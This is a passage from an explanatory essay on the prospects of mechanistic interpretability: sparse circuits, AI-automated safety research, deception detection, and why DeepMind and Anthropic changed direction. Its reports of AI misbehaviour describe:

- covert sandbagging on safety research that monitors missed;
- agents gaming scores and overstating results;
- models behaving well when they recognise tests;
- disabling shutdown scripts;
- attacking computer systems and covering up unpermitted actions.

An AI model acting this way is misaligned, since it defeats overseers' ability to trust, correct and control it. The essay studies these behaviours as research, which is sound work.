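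A different objection comes from computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between. Some critics argue that ecosystems and brains are irreducible, and that large AI models interacting with the world probably are too. If so, studying a model's internals would never predict its behaviour faster than running the model.

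Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, this would limit prediction more than explanation, since people who understand every line of a program often still have to run it to get the answer. Approximate predictions could still be possible, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. But irreducibility would be a problem for anyone who hopes to rule out dangerous behaviour by studying a model's internals, since they would need to know what the model will do in new situations.

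### What sparse circuits add

Gao answers such doubts with an experiment. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and others at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for training to spread one concept across many neurons.

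The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that were equally good at predicting text. The model did much worse on a task when the researchers instead froze the circuit and left the rest running.

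One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 small parts and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find where the quotation began.
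3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. To illustrate, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, while two in 80 tokens give 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one.

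The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, then confirmed that the complete model failed on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is the paper's strongest result because it meets the prediction standard for one behaviour and suggests that findings from a sparse model can also hold for a dense one.

Gao sees rapid progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out the MLPs. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to be readable.

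The evidence is also narrow. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and picked them because they looked simple. In one of the three, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, they only partly worked out the steps. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out parts that have another 1,217. The researchers thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing what task to look for.

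Computing power is a bigger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect models like these ever to match the most capable ones. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and ability.

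To explain models that already exist, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. They found the part of the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark, changed it, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark where a double one belonged. A test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with four layers.

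Sparse training may create readable structure rather than reveal structure that was already there. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Cammarata's later claim that ordinary neurons are already readable would, if it holds up, support the optimists. Gao and the other researchers acknowledge that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". So far, they have shown that networks can contain structure people can understand and that training can produce more of it, but not that the models people use consist mostly of such structure.

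### Keeping up with new models

Even if researchers could eventually understand any given model, its makers might have replaced it several times by then. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and in 2025 he worried that extremely capable systems could arrive within a year or two. He supported limits on chip exports to China partly because he thought a lead of a year or two would let American companies spend some of that time on interpretability.

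His case for winning the race rests on the speed of recent progress. He says that a year earlier researchers could neither trace a model's steps nor identify millions of concepts inside it, and that by the time he wrote they could do both. Goodfire adds that the field is tiny, with perhaps fewer than 150 full-time researchers by its best guess, and that other areas of AI advanced quickly once they attracted more people and computing power. A small field has room to grow, but growth from a low base doesn't show how much remains to be understood, and money and talent also go into making the models more capable.

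A better reason for hope is that researchers may not have to start again with each model, though how much this helps depends on how much of their knowledge carries over. If 90% of what they know about one model is still true of the next, then after three new models they keep about 73% of it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If half carries over each time, they keep 12.5%.

Gao expects much of what researchers learn about one model to carry over to later models, and thinks deep understanding will last longer than tricks that happen to work. Programmers can find a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals little, and they can easily misread what is happening. A debugger lets them stop the program and look inside, where they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, researchers who know *why* a safety method works are more likely to notice when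 a new model is about to break it. Gao also hopes that circuits will recur across models, so that researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

The bracket-counting mistake that appeared in both sparse and dense models is a small piece of evidence for this. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a less encouraging result from a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. If an explanation holds less well for a new format in the same model, researchers can't assume that it will hold for a new model.

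Efforts to read models might also make new models harder to read. A model trained not to trigger a deception detector may become honest, or it may keep deceiving in ways the detector misses. One person who replied to Gao thought this limits how well every such method can work. They expected ambitious interpretability to get further, because researchers who understood the cause of a problem could fix that cause instead of training against the detector. Another respondent warned that an advanced system might encrypt its thoughts. Nanda lists deliberate concealment among his reasons for doubt, though he grants that a model may have more trouble disguising its internal processing than its answers.

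The claim that researchers can keep up with AI models is the least well supported of the four so far. Biologists still don't fully understand the nervous system of the worm C. elegans, which was mapped in 1986 and, unlike AI models, hasn't changed since. The optimists' best answer is that the work won't have to rely on human researchers.

### AI systems as the workforce

AI systems already do some interpretability research. Amodei says Anthropic used a model to label the features that sparse autoencoders found, since no human team could read through 30 million of them. Goodfire says it uses increasingly capable AI agents for its own research, with promising results. Gao and the other sparse-circuit researchers suspect that the main obstacle to automation is a lack of good parts to describe, and hope that sparse circuits will supply them.

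The most detailed evidence that AI systems can do safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Working with Anthropic, they had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up an idea, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it for scoring. It then posted the result for the other agents to see and tried again.

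The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the agents had closed. The researchers combined three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one of them made the whole score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test hidden from the agents. The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems, and the gains held up on larger models.

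The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a person $150. The contest favored the agents, though, because they could learn from their failures, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

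For interpretability, a more important limitation is that the agents had to fix behaviour but did not have to explain it. A method counted as good if it raised the scores. Interpretability has few scores like that, and Gao thinks every existing technique scores zero on the strongest ones. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An agent rewarded for plausible explanations would have more room to cheat, since people easily believe wrong explanations.

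Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute turn this worry into a general argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts can't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge anyway, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Deciding what a probe's result implies about a model's honesty could well be one of these dangerous tasks.

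Training makes the problem worse. If people reward AI systems for research that looks right, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested. And because many agents may be copies of one model, they can all make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Later experiments would expose the error in most sciences, but in AI safety a company might release a dangerous model before that happens.

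Results from tests of research judgement are mixed. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well people and models choose experiments and draw conclusions, with the same coding agent doing the programming for everyone. It paid 24 experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading each and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. However, experiments on these tasks soon show whether an idea was good.

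Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, chance could move the result by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. General improvements in AI therefore don't seem to have fixed this weakness.

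AI models also have difficulty inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent training method that people had devised and the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Interpretability may need inventions of this kind if its present tools are designed to find the wrong parts.

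OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a more worrying problem than honest error or ordinary cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions presented them as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research, and it didn't say that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

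Bowkis and colleagues were worried even though they had deliberately assumed that the AIs doing the research were not sabotaging it. OpenAI's result means people can't take that assumption for granted. It also makes the plan circular, because one purpose of interpretability is to find out whether a model can be trusted, and the plan relies on models to do the interpretability.

People can escape this circle when they can check an explanation themselves, because they then don't have to trust whoever proposed it. For example, an agent that claims to understand a bracket-counting circuit can predict which lists will fool the model, and anyone can run the model on those lists to check. AI labour should therefore help most where an explanation makes predictions that are easy to test, such as what a neuron responds to or which input will cause an error. It will help least with questions where nobody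 knows the right answer, such as whether a model contains any hidden deception.

### From understanding to detecting deception

Many people want interpretability to succeed mainly because models might deceive us. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking suspects whether they are terrorists, because the answers may reveal something but are very unreliable. A clever model could give all the right answers. Its internal processing would seem much harder to fake, so researchers should examine that.

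Nanda used to believe this made interpretability a path to highly reliable safeguards, and his May 2025 essay explains why he changed his mind. He agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but thinks people excuse equally deep flaws in interpretability. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. If they find no sign of deception, they still have to decide how much of the model they must understand for that result to be meaningful, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

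He also thinks people underrate what they can learn without looking inside a model. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can edit that reasoning so the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it, and see what it does next. They can question many copies separately and look for contradictions. None of these methods is reliable either, but methods that fail for different reasons are much stronger together. If two checks each miss 10% of deceptive models, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. Interpretability could be valuable as one of these checks even if it is no better than the others.

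Nanda's conclusion is a forecast about future research, and he isn't very confident in it. He feels least able to predict what would happen if huge numbers of capable AI systems researched the problem, so AI labour is where he and the optimists could most easily come to agree. The evidence from 2026 suggests that such systems will be excellent at improving whatever people can measure, but people can't yet measure deception in real models.

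If all four claims were fully true, they would support the most demanding standard of "solved", a complete account of a given model. Researchers could read everything, find structure throughout, and have enough help to finish before the model was obsolete. They could probably also predict the model's behaviour in many new situations, though perhaps not faster than by running it. They would not necessarily have a reliable detector of deception, because they would also need to recognise deception that arose from parts that each looked harmless. The evidence supports weaker versions of the claims. Researchers have complete access to the model and can read some of its structure, some of that structure may carry over to new models, and AI systems can do the parts of the work that people can score. These weaker claims are enough to support tools that often help and real predictions about simple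 behaviours in small models.

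## Why two leading teams changed direction

Researchers' choices of what to work on are further evidence of what they think is achievable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks, and dropped that aim in 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. These decisions deserve more weight than a passing opinion, because each team had put years of work into the programme it was leaving. But a team might change direction for several reasons:

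- It now thinks the goal is impossible.
- It thinks the goal is possible but too slow to reach.
- Other work has become more urgent.
- Better tools have appeared.

A team may switch to more urgent work and still think as highly of its old goal as before, so the change alone is weak evidence about whether anyone will solve mechanistic interpretability.

### The harmful-intent experiment

Google DeepMind's team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team spent much of 2024 on this work, and judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few active features. But nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the autoencoder's, so the researchers couldn't tell what a better score meant. They decided to try sparse autoencoders on a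 task that people with no interest in interpretability would still care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless requests from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it.

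They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked the result on 1,014 of the same kind. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that can use only a few features, such as ones for danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

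They found the opposite. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe on a single autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training prompts and handled similar ones well, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspected that the autoencoder had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

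Part of the trouble was that the autoencoders lost information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. An autoencoder could therefore look almost perfect on familiar prompts while discarding information that the probes needed on unfamiliar ones.

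Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before the final comparison, so sparse autoencoders contributed to the linear probe's better result.

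However, simpler methods might have found the same clues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found accidental patterns and poor-quality data just as well without sparse autoencoders. They also compared probes across many datasets, and autoencoder probes rarely performed best. This support is useful but not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

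### What the experiment tested

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might have done worse in the comparison. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier performs better on new data when it relies on a few sensible concepts. He saw no strong reason to expect it would, so he didn't think people could learn much about sparse autoencoders in particular from a negative result.

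Another commenter illustrated the problem by supposing that the model represents "schmarmful" intent, an invented concept that matches the human label "harmful" 98% of the time. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but score lower than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading part of it.

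Smith and colleagues had considered similar explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoder might have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. A better autoencoder would fix only the second problem. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, so it is good evidence that these autoencoders were poor tools for this task, but weak evidence about whether the model has an intelligible set of features.

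Nanda told Marks that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind. Several other attempts to find practical uses had failed, sparse autoencoders had turned out to have many flaws, and most of the successes seemed contrived. He thought good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if sparse autoencoders were such an advance. Smith and colleagues also said their own results were too weak to justify a change of direction by themselves. They pointed to other groups' failures with sparse autoencoders, including attempts to steer models and to remove knowledge from them.

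Marks accepted much of this, but thought that some of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. He argued that if a method that involves no understanding does a job best, the job didn't need understanding. He counted a linear probe as such a method when researchers use it only to sort prompts and never examine the direction it found.

Marks had never expected a complete account of a model to be much more useful than a rough one. He saw sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of grouping activations, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. But he agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make".

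The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not rule out returning to them. Smith and colleagues noted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, also allows that a future kind of sparse autoencoder may do better, and says it is reasonable for people with a promising idea to keep trying.

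### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda and his colleagues announced the wider change on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they had been disappointed by progress in ambitious interpretability, including their own, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. Among the obstacles they listed were:

- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods still make large errors, with no sign that this will change. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error isn't just noise.
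- Networks repair themselves when researchers switch parts off, which makes experiments hard to read.
- Models now work over many steps, choose words partly at random and use other software, so there is much more to explain.
- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

The team also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to do things that safety researchers had long worried about and that they could study directly. The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour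 rose to about 8%.

The researchers needed very little understanding of the model to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single subtraction. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here. However, the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case the subtraction would have caused some of the behaviour the researchers found. Nanda's team doubted this but listed it as something to check.

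The team now builds its research around proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for goals researchers can't test yet. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything.

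The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. But when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, and Gemini always complied. They never needed to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change.)

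Proxy tasks can mislead too. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. One commenter added that some simple methods probably work because current models don't detect them. Researchers can get a model to reveal a secret by starting its answer for it with words like "My secret plan is", but a cleverer model may learn to recognize this technique. The commenter thought researchers should build models that recognize it and test their methods on those.

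The team asked itself whether it was giving up and answered "Maybe?" It had given up on completely reverse-engineering models, but not on making advanced AI safe, which was its original reason for wanting to reverse-engineer them. It called ambitious work "one bet among several" and could not rule out that the work would succeed with more time and money. But it wanted its own research to be useful within about ten years, and highly valued results within two to five, in case AI as capable as people arrived by then.

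### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's team had worked towards the same goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes its historical focus as a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and explaining how those interact. He writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards research it expects to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

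One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Checking a model's written reasoning, as Nanda's team did with Gemini, fails if the important steps never appear in the text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

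In 2025, reading the model's reasoning was enough for Google DeepMind's shutdown study, but if models do more of their thinking silently, researchers will need to look inside them more often. Rajamanoharan anticipated something like this in the discussion of the March 2025 results, and gave it as a reason to keep doing interpretability research even where simpler methods were then good enough.

The other main reason is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during testing and internal use, and a separate assessment of recent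 cybersecurity incidents. Unlike a planted flaw, a real incident raises a question that somebody needs answered, even if the available tools don't suit it.

Anthropic's team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. The team hopes this will help it anticipate how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Lindsey describes some of the newer work as studying models at different levels of abstraction, which suggests that the team no longer expects every useful explanation to start from the smallest parts.

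The team also continues to develop methods. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, and some positions add a lot of noise. The new version sorts the activations into groups, fits a table to each group, and combines the tables, mostly discarding those from groups with poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning (Texas would be such a step in the earlier question about Dallas). A tool like this could help people monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write out, even without a full account of the model.

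Both teams have given up making a complete breakdown of a network their main goal, but neither has abandoned sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team still recommends them for discovering things about a model that nobody thought to look for. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson of Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" and described a new variant.

### Which reasons fit

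The two teams give overlapping reasons, but with different emphasis:

| Possible reason | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | Not claimed; the team can't rule out success | Not claimed |
| The goal is too slow to reach | A main reason | Suggested by the 6-to-18-month horizon |
| Other work became urgent | Part of the case, because advanced AI may arrive soon | The main reason |
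| Better tools appeared | Simple, older tools did better on several tasks | Not a stated reason, although new tools had appeared |

Hendrycks, who had argued against mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome at Google DeepMind "entirely foreseeable". He can fairly say he predicted disappointment, but a team would be disappointed whether its goal was impossible or only very distant. The team's change of direction therefore doesn't establish his stronger claim that most of what a model does has no explanation a person could grasp.

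Google DeepMind's experience best fits the "too slow" explanation. Its researchers tried a leading method, measured what it could do and found less than they had hoped. This result is direct evidence about the method and some evidence about how long a complete account would take. Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence on this point, because Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about what the company needs now, and a company can move researchers to more urgent work without concluding that their earlier research was hopeless.

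New tools probably made the change at Anthropic easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into written descriptions. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Kantamneni had also led the 2025 study that found little use for sparse autoencoders. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post that accompanied another new tool, argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each partly right. It agrees with the pragmatists that researchers need to ground their work in real behaviour and data.

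A made-up example shows how far these changes might move someone's estimate of the probability that thorough understanding is out of reach. Suppose a team would change direction with probability 90% if it were out of reach, and 60% if it were achievable but years away, since the team would be tempted to switch to urgent work in either case. Seeing one team change direction would multiply the odds that thorough understanding is out of reach by 1.5, so someone who began at 50% would move to 60%. Two independent changes would take them to about 69%.

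These two changes weren't independent, however. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's statement, and the DeepMind team thanked him in it for making some of the same points earlier. The statement's main example was his team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both teams also work for companies that are racing to build more capable models and expect to need safety tools soon. The second announcement should therefore change people's views less than the first.

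### The case for carrying on

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death had been "greatly exaggerated". He cited OpenAI's sparse circuits as evidence of progress. He was giving his own opinion, not announcing the policy of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao's reply is a good answer to the claim that Google DeepMind showed the goal to be impossible, because the failures that troubled Nanda's team mostly involved sparse autoencoders, and Gao's sparse circuits come from a different method. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the work is too slow, because Nanda's team already doubted that readable models would become affordable, and the sparse-circuit researchers acknowledge the high cost. Gao and Nanda largely agree about what the methods can do today but disagree about whether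 to bet on them improving. Gao wrote his reply a year before Anthropic's announcement, which left one fewer large team supporting the ambitious programme.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's statement. He was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact, its fit with the team's strengths and whether it would produce results within ten years. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can rarely predict how those discoveries will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would succeed within a decade.

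Rohin Shah, who had worked on the March 2025 experiments, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the danger should generally prefer them. Ngo later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research, but he still wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that made safety research necessary.

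Nanda's team had expected this kind of objection and admitted that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs. They thought some researchers should do it, but that too many already did because they enjoyed it. The team was less sure that too many were pursuing complete reverse-engineering, and said this was hard to tell.

Ngo's examples count against only part of what Nanda's team proposes. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics, but his theory made predictions that other people could check. The team accepts such a prediction as a proxy task, for instance that a certain change to a model's activations will stop it from refusing requests. Ngo's objection is much stronger against the team's other demands, that research should serve a known safety goal and be useful within about ten years. A theory of cognition in neural networks might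 fail both tests for a long time and still matter more than anything that passed them. But people remember Newton's mechanics because it worked, and research without a clear use can also fail, as his years of work on alchemy did.

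## How an interpretability result can be tested

An explanation of a network can be clear and detailed but still wrong. Researchers often label a feature by reading the few passages that activate it most strongly, and people can find a theme in almost any small set of passages. The tools also impose structure, since a sparse autoencoder produces a short list of features whether or not the network works that way. And anyone who searches thousands of features will find some that fit a story by chance.

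An explanation of a neural network can look right by chance, as can a brain imaging result. In a well-known demonstration, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found apparent activity, because they had tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for similar errors in neural networks by comparing each explanation with explanations of random networks. An explanation that passes this check can still fail others, which catch different mistakes.

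### Try the method on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They made copies of the models whose weights were random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained ones. They then trained autoencoders on both kinds of network and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a larger language model, wrote a description of each feature and then used the description to pick out the words that activated the feature.

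The descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word looked the same twice. The random networks' scores were much closer to the trained networks' scores than to the control's.

One likely reason is that a random network still passes along information about which word it is reading. In one random network, the passages that most activated a feature contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature was responding to the letters "Stark", but Llama described it as if it represented a concept, nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

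Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained networks, but not in those of random ones. The autoencoders had therefore found something extra in the trained networks that the average score missed. Bricken and colleagues had noticed a similar difference in 2023 when they examined features by hand and couldn't make sense of most features of a random network except those for single words. Heap and colleagues, who later titled their work *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, criticise the scores but don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

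The "dead salmon" proposal turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the real network and to B random ones, score every explanation, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + B).

If none of 99 random networks scores as well as the real one, p is 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is 0.31, and the score is little evidence that the method found anything the network had learned.

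Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to the random direction it started from. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
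|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a chosen concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is somewhat less damning than it looks, because "close" allowed training to turn a direction by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit has a random component of 0.8 and a learned component of 0.6, so training could still change it substantially. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Concept detection didn't suffer, though. At one setting, the score was 0.70 for both the fixed and the fully trained autoencoders. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, so a good detection score is very weak evidence of learning.

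If a method does much better on a trained network than on networks with random weights, it has detected something the network learned in training. The method's description of it may still be wrong, or the network may never use it. This test requires access to the network's weights, so outsiders can run it on Pythia or Gemma but not on Claude.

### Compare it with an easier method

Researchers can also test whether a tool does a practical task better than a method that needs less compute, as Google DeepMind's team did when it compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. The result depends on which method they choose for the comparison.

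Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether tools that turn a model's activations into written descriptions capture information that the model has computed but can't report. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predict a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen received either the text itself or descriptions of a few of its activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question.

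The descriptions therefore gave better results than asking Qwen directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. Someone who only wants to know a writer's native language could skip the activations and ask Opus, but Opus's answer wouldn't show what Qwen had inferred about the writer, because Opus might use cues that Qwen didn't.

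Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less encouraging comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested how well several methods could predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including the kind Bazzani and Mossing studied, did no better than one that used only the transcript.

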